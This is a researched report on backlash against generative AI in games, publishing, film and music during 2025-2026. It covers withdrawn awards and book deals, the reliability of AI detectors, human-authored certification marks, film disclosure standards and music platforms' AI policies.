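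*Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, by the French studio Sandfall Interactive, came out in April 2025 with a few AI-generated placeholder textures, which Sandfall replaced within days. On 18 December 2025 the Indie Game Awards named it Game of the Year and best debut. Two days later the organisers took back both prizes because they do not accept games made with generative AI, and Sandfall had told them when it entered the game that it had used none. The Game Awards, a much bigger ceremony, had also named it Game of the Year, a week before the Indie Game Awards did, and did not withdraw its prizes. The game had sold more than 5 million copies by October, so losing the two indie prizes can't have affected its success much.

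That same week, Swen Vincke, chief executive of Larian Studios, the Belgian developer of *Baldur's Gate 3*, told Bloomberg that staff were using generative AI to explore ideas, prepare presentations and write placeholder text for their next game, *Divinity*. They also used it in developing concept art, the sketches that establish how a game will look. Vincke said that none of this material would appear in the finished game, but many fans and artists were still angry. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 9 January 2026, he announced that Larian would stop using generative AI for concept art so that nobody could doubt where the art came from.

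Larian's concession reached further into the production process than Ubisoft's, even though players had no bad picture to point to. The cost of conceding (C in the model of when companies give way) was probably small. Vincke had told Bloomberg that the tools had not made the studio much more efficient, and Larian already employed more than 20 concept artists.

Even a small use of AI can start a dispute, as happened with *Big Walk*. The Australian studio House House, known for *Untitled Goose Game*, released this co-operative puzzle game in August 2026 and entered it for the 2027 Independent Games Festival. On 9 November, 19 of the festival's jurors pledged not to vote for any game that used generative AI in any capacity, including code. They cited harm to jobs and the environment, and the training of models on people's work without consent. *House House Discloses AI Use For 'Under 0.1%' Of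 Big Walk's Code* (LeBlanc, 2026) reports that the game was one reason for their stance, although the jurors did not name it.

The next day, House House published an account of its AI use, which Demonxz95 reproduces in *House House Responds to Its AI Controversy Regarding Big Walk*. The studio estimated that AI had played a part in well under 0.1% of the code and none of the art. Its main example was a fault that made the game run 50% slower for about 20 seconds at sunrise and sunset, because the graphics software was drawing the shadows of distant objects behind the player. An engineer at Unity, the company that makes the software, concluded that what the studio wanted was impossible. A chatbot then suggested an approach, which the developers rewrote extensively, ending up with about ten lines of code. House House hadn't mentioned any of this on Steam because Valve does not ask about code,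 though the studio had described it in its festival entry.

Refunds and negative reviews followed, according to the headline of GamesRadar+'s *Big Walk devs admit to gen AI use*, published on 10 November. Nobody has given a figure for the refunds. They may have been few, because Steam normally gives refunds only within 14 days of purchase, and the game had been out for three months. Demonxz95 noted that more than half of the reviews posted that day were still positive. House House, the game's developer, apologised to people whose standards it had not met, called its lack of an internal AI policy a failure and promised to write one.

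The festival's jurors may do more damage to *Big Walk* than the reviewers. Panels of roughly seven to ten people choose the finalists in each category, so a few withheld votes could keep a game off the list, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *A chatbot helped fix ten lines of an indie game*. Some coverage reported that the festival had disqualified *Big Walk*, but Popular AI had found no such ruling by 28 November.

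House House told the festival about a few lines of code that no player could have found, and a dispute followed. Another studio in its position now has a reason not to disclose its use of AI. House House, however, worried that voluntary disclosures like its own might make AI seem normal or inevitable.

### Games that sold well anyway

*Arc Raiders*, a shooter that the Swedish studio Embark released on 30 October 2025, used AI-generated speech for some of its characters. Embark had trained the voices on recordings of actors who had agreed to this and been paid, and it said so on Steam. The practice drew heavy criticism, and Eurogamer gave the game two stars out of five largely because of it. By January 2026 the game had sold more than 12 million copies, so sales alone gave Embark little reason to replace the voices. That March, however, Embark's chief executive, Patrick Söderlund, said the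 studio had re-recorded some of the lines with actors since launch, because a professional actor is better than AI.

The evidence from *Call of Duty*, Activision's series of military shooters, is less clear. In December 2024 players of *Black Ops 6* noticed a picture of an undead Santa Claus who seemed to have six fingers on one hand. Two months later Activision disclosed on the game's Steam page that it used generative AI tools to help develop some assets. *Black Ops 6* was the best-selling game of 2024 in the United States, according to the market research firm Circana, but most of those sales came before the picture drew attention.

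Activision used AI again in *Black Ops 7*, released in November 2025, and players objected again. Launch sales in Europe were less than half those of *Black Ops 6*, according to the newsletter The Game Business. The drop shouldn't be attributed to the objections, because the game's story mode also had poor reviews and the game was competing with both *Arc Raiders* and a very successful new *Battlefield*.

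Unlike SHOGUN 2's remaster, these games had the advantage that plenty of people enjoyed playing them. People also play them with friends, so a player who boycotts one may have to give up an evening with the group. The original SHOGUN 2 was an obvious substitute for the remaster, and many of the remaster's buyers already owned it.

### What gives players leverage

Bad reviews on Steam lower a score that other shoppers see, and they can accumulate quickly. The remaster drew 677 reviews on its first day, most of them negative. Only people who own a game can review it there, so the critics are paying customers who can also ask for a refund, which reverses the sale. Refunds are most useful in a game's first two weeks and least useful against something that comes to light months later, as with *Big Walk*.

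Many developers share the players' dislike of AI. In the Game Developers Conference's *2026 State of the Game Industry* survey of about 2,300 professionals, 52% thought generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry, up from 30% in 2025 and 18% in 2024, and only 7% thought it was having a positive one. A studio head who gives in to players may therefore please the staff too, while resisting may mean fighting both groups. In the model, this raises S, the cost in staff, and may lower C.

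Festival jurors come from the same circles. Marshall (2026), in *How Big Walk inspired a new wave of debate on genAI*, describes the jury pool as creatives, critics and developers who tend to oppose AI. Some publishers also oppose it. In 2025 Pocketpair, the Japanese company behind the monster-catching game *Palworld*, said that its new publishing arm would not take on games that use generative AI because "we don't believe in it", as John Buckley, who runs the arm, put it. Pocketpair has since said that players do not want AI in games either. *Arc Raiders* and *Crimson Desert* suggest that this is too sweeping, since many players would rather not have AI in games but will still buy a game they like.

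### Accusations against studios that used no AI

When Pocketpair's *Palworld* became a hit in January 2024, people claimed that the company had used AI to design the game's creatures. They pointed to an earlier Pocketpair game in which players generate pictures with AI. The company denied the claim, and no evidence for it has emerged.

A small studio can find it harder to dismiss an accusation of using AI-generated art. In 2025 Stamina Zero, the developer of the platform game *Little Droid*, got its trailer onto PlayStation's YouTube channel, a rare chance for a studio of its size. Commenters said the cover art was AI-generated. The developers responded by publishing early sketches and the layered Photoshop file, The Verge reported. They could do this because they had kept their working files and controlled the art. A studio that had bought a picture from a freelancer might not have had such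 files to publish.

Players want studios to pay human artists, but false accusations of using AI give studios less reason to do so, besides harming the people accused. A studio that pays human artists expects to avoid a backlash, and that benefit shrinks if players attack human-made art as well. Critics who treat extra fingers as a sign of AI will also accuse human artists who draw hands badly.

### What studios changed and what they kept

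Nearly every concession here concerned something that players could see or hear.

| Game | What the company changed | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| SHOGUN 2 | Sega took the remaster off sale | Creative Assembly still allows AI for analysis, debugging and quick prototypes |
| *Anno 117* | Ubisoft replaced one image | Ubisoft announced no end to its use of AI tools in development |
| *Divinity* | Larian dropped AI from concept art | Larian is still trying AI for other work |
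| *Arc Raiders* | Embark re-recorded some lines with actors | Embark still uses AI-generated speech |
| *Call of Duty* | Activision added a notice on Steam | Activision still uses AI to help make assets |
| *Big Walk* | House House promised an AI policy | House House announced no plan to remove the AI-assisted code |
| *1666: Amsterdam* | Panache removed its AI material and promised to use no more | Nothing, according to Désilets |

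A firm rule against generative AI may cover only part of a company. Creative Assembly belongs to Sega, whose forthcoming *Crazy Taxi: World Tour* has background assets made with generative AI, according to GameSpot reporting that Gamereactor cites.

The developers' survey helps explain the pattern. About 36% of respondents used generative AI in their own work. Of these, 81% used it for research and brainstorming and 47% for help with code, but only 19% for generating assets and 5% for features that players interact with. Players therefore object mainly to the least common uses, so a studio can give up AI-generated pictures and still keep most of what its staff use AI for.

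These decisions were all about how studios use AI. None of the studios asked an AI developer to test or restrict a model differently, and few players demanded it. Larian came closest when Vincke said that any model it used to make in-game assets would be trained on data the studio owned. That would address an objection about consent and copyright, but it would not make the model safer.

The festival jurors are trying to apply the same objection to code, where it will be much harder to enforce. Popular AI asked whether a game should lose a vote if a developer had a chatbot explain an error message but wrote the fix alone, or read an AI-assisted answer on a forum and then worked out their own solution. The finished game would contain no trace of the AI in either case, so the jurors would have to rely on the developer to tell them.

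## Book publishing: withdrawn titles and "human authored" marks

Readers who suspect that AI wrote a novel usually have only its style as evidence, whereas players caught games studios using AI by spotting distorted hands and faces. Style is weaker evidence because human writers produce clichés too, but suspicion was still enough to end several book deals in 2026. The best-documented case is *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard.

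### Shy Girl

In February 2025 Ballard self-published *Shy Girl*, a book about a woman whom a wealthy man hires to act as his pet. Hachette, one of the largest publishers in the United States, then bought it, released a British edition that November and planned an American one for April 2026. According to SHuSH's *Shy Girl is a window to the future*, the first accusations of AI use came about six months before Hachette bought the book. On 29 January 2026 the YouTube channel Frankie's Shelf posted a video, two hours and forty minutes long, that went through the book line by line and argued that it was AI slop. The video had almost 1.4 million views when SHuSH wrote about it.

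Thad McIlroy, a publishing consultant, heard about the accusations from an account executive at Pangram, which sells AI-detection software. He obtained the British text and sent it to Pangram, whose software classed 78.4% of it as AI-generated. Two other services agreed. McIlroy took the story to the New York Times, which also ran the text through several detectors. The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* reports that the newspaper found gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and too many lists of three.

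The Times approached Hachette on 18 March. The next day Hachette cancelled the American edition of the horror novel *Shy Girl* and said it would discontinue the British one. It had concluded that AI generated large portions of the book, according to The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*.

Ballard denies using AI and says an acquaintance she hired to edit the self-published version used it without her knowledge. "My name is ruined for something I didn't even personally do," she told the Times, adding that she was taking legal action. Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, points out that Ballard is conceding that AI had some part in the text. How large a part is unclear from Ballard's account, and a score of 78.4% can't show whether a model drafted the passages or reworked her own. Hachette asks authors to disclose AI use, according to Counter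 Craft's *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel*, but it is unclear whether anyone asked Ballard before buying the book.

The order of events suggests that the newspaper mattered more to Hachette than the readers did. Readers had complained for months without effect, but Hachette acted within a day of hearing from the Times. The company said its review was long and thorough, though SHuSH suspects it took about 24 hours. McIlroy finds it hard to believe that nobody at Hachette knew of the accusations, because publishers buy self-published books largely based on online chatter, as Publishers Weekly (2026) reports. If he is right, Hachette tolerated its readers' suspicions until a national newspaper was about to print them. King found the same pattern in older boycotts, where press coverage, rather than falling sales, predicted concessions.

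The British edition had sold only 1,800 print copies, so most of the pressure came from damage to reputation, not lost sales. Conceding cost little because the American edition had not come out yet.

Copyright is a rival explanation. American law does not protect text that a machine generated without enough human authorship, so a publisher might pay for a novel that others could legally copy in part. Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) gives this as a major reason publishers care. Copyright explains the timing less well, since the legal risk was the same in November as in March. However, Hachette may not have had detailed evidence until the Times supplied it.

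### Deals that collapsed later in 2026

In July the Macmillan imprint Minotaur won a fourteen-way auction for *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, a crime novel by Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in Dallas. The reported price for it and a second book ranged from $2 million to $4 million. An editor then accused Falade of using AI to write parts of the novel, according to KERA News' *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026). Falade's agents questioned him again, said that aspects of his story had changed, and withdrew the book. They said they could no longer authenticate how the manuscript had evolved, but did not say that AI had written it.

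Falade says he used AI for research and wrote the book himself. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) adds that he ran a model on his own computer and asked it, among other things, about the chemistry of disposing of a body. He has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages. He suspects people doubted him partly because he is black. The two sides disagree about whether the agents asked him about AI before the auction.

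The agents gave up a commission of at least $300,000, by Plagiarism Today's estimate. That is good evidence that their doubts were sincere, but it doesn't show they were correct. Agents also have to protect editors' trust, because their later sales depend on it.

In November the London agent Sara O'Keefe dropped the debut novelist Kathryn O'Connor Mertens after a detector classed her book, *Wild Horse Country*, as AI-written. According to O'Keefe's letter to colleagues, which Kathleen Schmidt reposted, O'Connor Mertens had told her categorically that she had not used AI, and two detectors, Grammarly's and Winston's, had classed portions of the book as human. A British publisher then ran it through Pangram, which classed it as AI. O'Connor Mertens showed O'Keefe eleven drafts and a notebook of plans, and said she had used Grammarly only for punctuation, grammar and formatting, but O'Keefe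 still suspended every deal. These reportedly included a two-book sale to Ullstein in Germany and offers in the Netherlands and Italy, according to *Agent pulls debut Wild Horse Country after a Pangram flag* (2026) from Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software and so has an interest in how people see such cases. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that O'Connor Mertens still denies using AI and says her drafts, handwritten notes and research prove it.

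The Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien won France's Prix du Roman Fnac for *C'était ça ou mourir* before the accusations of AI use began. In September, a pseudonymous account on X posted Pangram results that classed the whole novel as AI-generated, and the Goncourt prize dropped it from its long list, according to Entangled Text's *Prize-winning French novelist dropped from Goncourt list* (2026). Orélien replied that he had drafted the book in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

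Thélyson Orélien's Quebec publisher, Boréal, at first kept selling his novel. Entangled Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale amid* (2026) reports that he had by then admitted that, more than a decade earlier, he plagiarised passages in a short story and an opinion piece. Boréal ended the relationship after outside analysts found AI-related markers in the metadata of some of his files. Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over* (2026) says Boréal could not establish how he had used AI and thought there might never be a definitive answer. The German publisher Rowohlt then cancelled its edition.

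Metadata is better evidence of AI use than style, because people also overuse em dashes and that habit doesn't affect metadata. But metadata doesn't show which sentences a model wrote. Orélien's admitted plagiarism had already damaged his credibility, so his case can't show what an AI accusation alone would have done.

### Whether anyone can tell

Minerva Suvanto and colleagues tested whether people and software could tell human-written detective fiction from AI rewrites, in a study published in January 2026 and described by SmarterArticles. They cut twelve novels by Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers into 8,068 excerpts of about 100 words and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one. They showed 119 people five pairs each, with 90 seconds to say which excerpt a human wrote. The participants got 297 of 595 pairs right, or 49.9%, about what guessing would produce.

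Software did far better using only counts of individual words, and the most accurate classifier was right 98.1% of the time. It relied heavily on GPT-4.1's more varied vocabulary. The model tended to write "remarked" or "responded" where Christie wrote "said". The researchers measured an entropy of 9.164 bits per word for the model and 8.875 for the novelists. Each extra bit doubles the effective number of words in use, so the model's effective vocabulary was about 22% larger (2^0.289 ≈ 1.22).

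SmarterArticles goes too far in taking this as proof that editors who say they can "just tell" are fooling themselves. The participants saw very short passages that a model had rewritten from good originals, whereas an editor reads a whole manuscript. Experience also matters. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) gave 300 non-fiction articles to five people who often used language models for writing, and the majority vote misclassified only one. The readers who first suspected *Shy Girl* may well have had similar experience.

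The classifier's 98% accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because it was tested on the same two novelists and the same model it was trained on. Real manuscripts come from thousands of writers and dozens of models. Even at 98% accuracy, it would misjudge about 15 of the 800 excerpts in an 80,000-word novel. Averaging over the whole book removes most of these errors if they are random, but it doesn't help an author whose natural style resembles a model's.

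A low error rate can still produce many false accusations if most authors are honest. Suppose a publisher scans 1,000 manuscripts, 50 of which contain a lot of AI-written text. Its detector catches 95% of those 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 47 correctly and 10 wrongly, so roughly one in six accused authors is innocent. If only 10 manuscripts contained that much AI-written text, about half of the accused would be innocent. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any detector.

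Detectors also differ greatly in quality. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2023) found that seven early detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. Newer software is much better, and Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas (2025) measured very few false positives from Pangram on longer texts. O'Keefe therefore had some reason to trust Pangram over two rivals that disagreed with it. But she had tested only portions of the book with the rivals, and a detector's average accuracy cannot establish whether a particular author used AI.

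Friedman says that most writers' organisations, including the Authors Guild, distrust detectors. Some publishers, she notes, use them to start a conversation with an author, because a third party's score feels less like a personal accusation. In the *Wild Horse Country* case, however, the score nearly ended the conversation. O'Keefe wrote in her letter that she had heard of the concerns at nine that morning, and she had already dropped her client by the time she wrote it.

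An author wrongly accused of using AI has no sure way to disprove it. Drafts are the obvious defence, and O'Connor Mertens had eleven and Falade had time-stamped ones, but sceptics can reply that a model could have produced those too. *Little Droid*'s developers could clear themselves with a layered Photoshop file, but a finished text contains no comparable record of how it was made.

### What readers prefer

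Readers who object to AI prose might just be objecting to bad prose. The best test of this so far is *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon. In the study, trained writers and AI models imitated 50 award-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Then 159 readers, some of them experts, compared the excerpts in pairs without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

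When the researchers gave the models only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing. The odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower numbers favour the humans. Ordinary readers' preferences were mixed. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT by training it further on each author's complete works. After this, the experts preferred the AI's writing, with an odds ratio of 1.87 for quality and 8.16 for faithfulness to the author's style. The fine-tuning and the writing cost a median of $81 per author.

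Fine-tuning also made the excerpts much harder to detect. The best detector flagged 97% of the excerpts from the first round but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned model. So detectors may mostly catch careless users, and a determined publisher could remove the kind of clichés that readers complained about in *Shy Girl*. Excerpts of this length cannot test whether AI can sustain a plot for 300 pages.

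Telling people that AI wrote something changes their opinion of it, but perhaps not their behavior. In an experiment that Martin Abel and Reed Johnson described in 2025, more than 650 people read the first half of a short story written by ChatGPT. Half were told that AI wrote it, and the rest believed the novelist Jason Brown had. Those told about the AI rated the story as more predictable and less authentic, but they gave up as much of their payment and time to read the ending as the others did. Almost 40% of all participants said afterwards that they would have paid less for a story by AI.

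Disclosing AI use lowered ratings but not spending, at least among readers who were already halfway through. A label might put off more people choosing a novel in a shop, since they haven't started reading it. If the result holds for whole books, bad reviews and headlines are a bigger risk to publishers than lost sales.

### The Human Authored and Organic Literature marks

If style is poor evidence of whether AI wrote a book, writers can try to vouch for their work in advance. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced its Human Authored certification in January 2025. An author declares that a person wrote the text, signs a licence to use a trademarked logo, and gets an entry in a public database. Authors can still use AI to check spelling and grammar, do research or brainstorm, because the mark covers only the words of the book. The Guild relies on the author's declaration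 instead of inspecting manuscripts first. An author who lies breaks the licence, so the Guild can withdraw the logo and enforce its trademark.

The Society of Authors launched a Human Authored scheme in Britain on 11 March 2026, eight days before Hachette cancelled *Shy Girl*. John Degen wrote in a comment on SHuSH's article that the Writers' Union of Canada also wants to bring the scheme to its members.

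Books By People, a British company founded in 2025, certifies publishers instead of individual authors. It asks publishers how their staff and writers work and checks samples of their books. Approved publishers can print an "Organic Literature" stamp on their titles. The company allows minor uses of AI, such as formatting or coming up with ideas. The first book to carry the stamp was *Telenovela* by Gonzalo C. Garcia, from the small press Galley Beggar. A single false claim could discredit a publisher's whole list, so a publisher risks more than an individual author does.

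Neither mark would necessarily have saved the deals that authors lost. O'Connor Mertens had already given her agent a firm assurance and signed an agreement that banned AI beyond background research, much as the Guild asks. This did not protect her once a detector contradicted her. An author can also sign in good faith without knowing what a freelance editor did, as Ballard's account suggests. Most human-written books carry neither mark, so readers cannot conclude anything from a missing one.

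### Amazon's rule

Amazon has more influence over self-published books than any writers' organisation. Since September 2023 it has required authors who use Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, to declare AI-generated text, images and translations. Text created by AI counts as AI-generated even if the author edits it heavily. Authors don't have to declare AI-assisted work, meaning work they wrote themselves and then edited, checked or improved with AI.

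Amazon does not show readers these declarations, whereas Steam publishes much of what developers declare. The rule lets Amazon monitor its catalogue but does not help customers avoid AI-written novels. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that Coral Hart told the Guardian she had produced 370 novels with AI since 2025 under 21 pen names, and that she advises other authors not to disclose their use of AI. An author could withhold this from readers and still comply with Amazon's rule by declaring it to Amazon.

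In November 2025 Amazon introduced Kindle Translate, its own AI tool for translating self-published books, and said the translations would carry a visible label. So labelling AI text on a product page is evidently practical, but Amazon has chosen not to do it for novels.

### Who applies the pressure, and what it has changed

Writers have made the broadest demands. In June 2025 about 70 authors, including Lauren Groff, R. F. Kuang and Dennis Lehane, published an open letter to the five biggest American publishers, and more than 1,100 people added their names within a day. The letter asked publishers to pledge that they would never release books created by machines or invent AI "authors", and that they would keep human staff and hire only human narrators for audiobooks. In its response to NPR, Simon & Schuster made none of these pledges but said it took the concerns seriously and was working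 to protect its authors' intellectual property.

Most of the doubts in 2026 also came from people in or near the trade. An editor questioned Falade's book and a publisher scanned O'Connor Mertens's, and the public had read neither. In November, two artists on Instagram questioned the cover of *This Crown Will Not Rule Me*, a fantasy novel by Ilona Andrews. Its publisher, Tor, withdrew the cover after confirming that the cover artist had used generative AI. Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026) reports that both the author's contract and the cover artist's had banned generative AI. Andrews, the pen name of a married couple, now plans to ask for the project files of all commissioned art.

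Readers still influence these decisions, because publishers and agents try to anticipate their reactions. The book industry researcher Rachel Noorda told Publishers Weekly that limits on authors' use of AI tend to reflect a market position rather than pure principle. O'Keefe wrote that she could not represent work that was AI-generated "or enhanced". Copyright alone would not require so strict a rule, since an author normally keeps the rights to a novel that software has merely polished. Part of the rule must come from either fear of readers' reactions or the trade's own dislike of AI.

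Contracts have changed the most. Clauses in which authors promise not to use AI-generated text are becoming more common, according to Degen. Penguin Random House, whose contracts require "original" work, has trained its editors to agree on limits to AI use with authors and illustrators. These rules restrict authors and illustrators much more than publishers. Hachette says it uses AI for "operational" tasks, such as short marketing texts, but not for "creative" ones, and admits that the two can be hard to distinguish. It had also been in talks with Alighieria, a company that makes AI editing software, according to RealClearBooks' *On Hachette's Internal Use of AI* (2026). Ballard says that AI entered her book during editing.

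The campaign has done less for narrators and translators. A month before the open letter, Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, said it would offer publishers more than 100 AI voices. Five months after the letter, Amazon launched Kindle Translate, an AI translation service. A synthetic narrator costs far less than a human one, and many books that sell only a few hundred copies would otherwise have no audiobook. A pledge to use only human narrators is therefore expensive to keep, whereas a large publisher loses very little by cancelling one suspect novel.

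## Film and music: "No AI Used" credits, AI labels and bans

The end credits of *Heretic*, a 2024 horror film starring Hugh Grant, include the sentence "No generative AI was used in the making of this film." The directors, Scott Beck and Bryan Woods, are outspoken critics of AI in film-making. Like the book trade's "human authored" marks, their credit depends on the honesty of the people making the claim. Viewers see it only after buying a ticket and watching the film, so it can't guide their purchase. The credit also doesn't define generative AI, so viewers can't tell whether the directors would have counted tools such as software that cleans up a noisy recording.

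### Human Provenance in Film

In 2026 the Mise En Scène Company (MSC) set out to turn such statements into an industry standard. MSC, a sales agency with offices in London, New York and Toronto, sells the rights to independent films to distributors around the world. In February it put the words "No AI Used" on its marketing at the European Film Market in Berlin. In May it launched a standard called Human Provenance in Film at the Cannes film market.

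Human Provenance in Film's *AI Disclosure Taxonomy* (2026) sorts films by whether AI enhanced people's creative work or replaced it. There are three categories:

- No AI Used means that nobody used an AI tool at any stage, from development to post-production. An AI tool is any software that uses machine learning to produce, modify or optimise content, so AI noise reduction is enough to rule a film out.
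- Assistive AI means that AI improved something people had made or filmed, for example by adjusting its colours or restoring old footage.
- Generative AI means that AI did a creative or production job that a person would otherwise have done, such as composing the music or building a background.

A film gets the highest category that applies to any part of it. One AI-generated background therefore puts a film in the same category as one made entirely with AI, a weakness Steam's label shares. The producer can describe the details on the form, but according to Human Provenance in Film's *Questions about the standard*, that description goes to buyers, while audiences would see only the category.

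*The Brutalist*, which won three Academy Awards in 2025, shows how hard it is to separate assistive from generative uses of AI. Kasperson recounts in *AI & the craft* that the film's makers used AI to fine-tune the actors' Hungarian accents. Under the draft standard, AI-assisted sound clean-up is assistive, but using AI to regenerate any part of a performance is generative. The film could fit either category, depending on how one describes the accent work.

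The draft is also unclear about AI used in development. A film whose writer brainstormed with a chatbot can't claim No AI Used, which excludes AI in development. Yet the draft also says that AI used only in development needs no classification if none of its output reaches the screen. The draft also differs from MSC's own website, where *Human Provenance in Film* counts AI in marketing against a film and treats spell-checking as assistive AI, whereas the draft leaves both out.

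The producer signs the declaration and files it with the chain of title, the documents that prove who owns a film. The producer normally does this when delivering the film to a sales agency, or directly to a platform, broadcaster or festival. Before signing, the producer must collect written statements from co-producers and contractors. Human Provenance in Film's *How the standard works in practice* advises producers to write this requirement into contracts before shooting starts, because effects studios keep the best records of which tools they used. The sales agency then includes the classification in every licence it sells.

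The signature is a warranty, a contractual promise that the statement is true, and the producer is liable if it is false. Nobody audits the film. Human Provenance in Film argues that no technical system can reliably detect AI across all kinds of production, and that audits would cost independent film-makers too much. Film buyers already accept signed promises about music rights and locations on the same terms. A distributor deceived by a false statement could presumably sue, but a viewer has no contract with the producer.

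Adoption seems to have been slow. All six films that MSC was selling at Cannes carried the No AI Used label, according to MSC (2026). But MSC's *Marché du Film* shows that the company was still looking for founding signatories at the market, and its pages on the initiative list none. The draft was open for comment until 31 October 2026. Even widespread adoption might not help audiences much, since platforms and festivals can choose whether to display the classification. Amazon's rule for self-published books has the same gap, because customers aren't told about the AI use that is disclosed to Amazon.

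MSC has a commercial interest in the label. It hopes human-made films will become a "new asset class" that holds its value like fine art, and it wants streaming services to offer a No AI Used filter and perhaps charge extra for such films. Its chief executive, Paul Yates, told The Telegraph (in an article reposted on neomag's *ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle*) that the distinction was "starting to matter commercially". MSC says buyers and film-makers responded to the label at once, but that isn't evidence that labelled films sell for more, and MSC benefits if people believe they do. The company has promised to hand the standard to an independent body and lets anyone use it for free, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

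Others in the film industry want labels too. Yates was responding to Thierry Frémaux, the head of the Cannes festival, who had said that films using AI would need some sort of label. In September, Kaufman's *The Film Industry Needs an AI Rating System* (2026) proposed a system modelled on Hollywood's age ratings. *You Don't Have to Use AI in Your Film* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that distributors, insurers and legal teams now expect film-makers to prove human authorship. They mainly fear legal liability, so they would want much of this paperwork even if audiences didn't object to AI.

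### Netflix's 300 titles

While MSC was promoting films made without AI, Netflix told its investors in its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), dated 16 July, that roughly 300 of its titles that year had used generative AI, mostly in post-production. The letter names three of them, including the Indian series *Glory*, and mentions larger crowds and historical battles. Netflix said that without AI, some productions would have had to leave out important shots. Fortune (2026) reported that Netflix had used AI to make 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast and at half the cost.

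Some of the press was scornful. Film Stories' *Netflix has used generative AI in around 300 of its films* (2026) told readers to brace themselves for "slopageddon". But subscribers did not leave in noticeable numbers. Netflix's cancellation rate in the third quarter, which began two weeks before the letter, was lower than a year earlier, worldwide and in the United States. It was also lower than Netflix had forecast, according to EconoTimes' *Netflix Says Member Churn Improved Year Over Year in Third Quarter* (2026).

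Netflix's revenue also came close to the forecast in the letter that disclosed the AI use. The company forecast $12.86 billion for the third quarter and took in $12.87 billion. If subscribers leaving had reduced revenue by 1% for the whole quarter, the loss would have been about $129 million. Other gains could have hidden a loss of that size, but the cancellation rate should still have risen.

Outsiders depend on Netflix for most of this information, because it stopped publishing subscriber numbers in 2025 (Morningstar's *Netflix Earnings*, 2026). The data firm Apptopia estimated that more American users were abandoning the app, but it counts people who haven't opened the app for 30 days, and they may still be paying. Netflix's shares also fell after the July letter, but Morningstar attributed the fall mainly to the company's decision to publish viewing figures less often. In October, the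 fund manager John Belton listed investors' worries in Winnipeg Free Press' *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (2026), and AI was not among them.

Polls might suggest a stronger reaction. Human Provenance in Film cites a Deloitte survey of 3,517 American consumers, 70% of whom would prefer a film written by a person to one written by generative AI. It also cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy Baringa, in which 77% wanted to know whether AI had created what they were watching. If a film or other creative work were made wholly by AI, 31% said they would refuse to watch it and another 41% would have reservations.

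These questions are about AI writing a script or making a whole film, but Netflix says it uses AI mostly in post-production. A viewer could dislike the idea of an AI screenwriter and still not mind an AI-generated crowd. The figures also don't separate AI-generated actors from technical effects, the distinction that matters most for Netflix. The draft film standard tries to separate them by classifying smoothing an actor's skin as assistive AI and reconstructing any part of the performance as generative AI.

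Subscribers who do object to AI effects can do little about it in practice. Netflix named only three of the 300 titles in its letter, so subscribers can't avoid the rest, and cancelling means giving up everything else on the service. If Netflix banned AI, it would lose the savings in time and money. In the model of when companies give way, N was apparently close to zero and C was high.

### Bandcamp, Deezer and Spotify

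Music platforms' policies vary much more. In January 2026 Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, announced a ban on music made wholly or in substantial part by AI and on any use of AI to impersonate other artists. Listeners can report tracks, and Bandcamp reserves the right to remove music on suspicion alone. The ban probably costs the company little, since people shop there largely to support musicians they like. But removing music on suspicion exposes human musicians to the kind of false accusation that novelists now face.

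The French streaming service Deezer allows AI music but makes it harder to come across. It has run a detection tool since early 2025, and that June it became the first streaming service to label fully AI-generated music, according to Deezer (2025). It also keeps such tracks out of its recommendations, playlists and charts. In July 2026 it said it would delete AI tracks that were linked to fraud or had not been played for several months, according to Belfiore (2026) in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*. By October 2026 it had excluded more than 42 million tracks from recommendations, Wendel (2026) reported for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Deezer also announced that it would add a switch before the end of the year to remove fully AI-generated music from search results.

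Spotify's policy is milder. In September 2025 it banned unauthorised imitations of artists' voices, announced a spam filter and said it had removed more than 75 million spam tracks in a year. It also backed a voluntary industry format that lets artists state in the credits whether AI produced the vocals, instruments or post-production, and said it would not rank tracks lower for disclosing AI. A few months earlier, an invented band called the Velvet Sundown had gathered over a million monthly listeners on Spotify before its makers admitted using AI, so the company had reason to expect more complaints. But voice cloning and spam also harm record companies, whose music Spotify depends on, and the policy's enforceable rules protect those companies.

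None of this has slowed the supply of AI music. Fully AI-generated tracks made up 28% of Deezer's daily uploads in September 2025, 34% in November and 44% in April 2026. By July they were more than half, as Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026) also reported. Nearly 90,000 arrived every day in October, according to *Deezer, 하루 9만 곡 밀려드는 AI 음악 검색서 지운다…청취 비중은 1~3%에 그쳐* (송, 2026).

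AI music accounts for only 1 to 3% of streams on Deezer. Deezer (2026) classed 85% of the AI music streams in 2025 as fraudulent, typically the work of bots that play a track repeatedly to generate royalties. If that rate still holds, real people playing AI music account for 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams on the platform.

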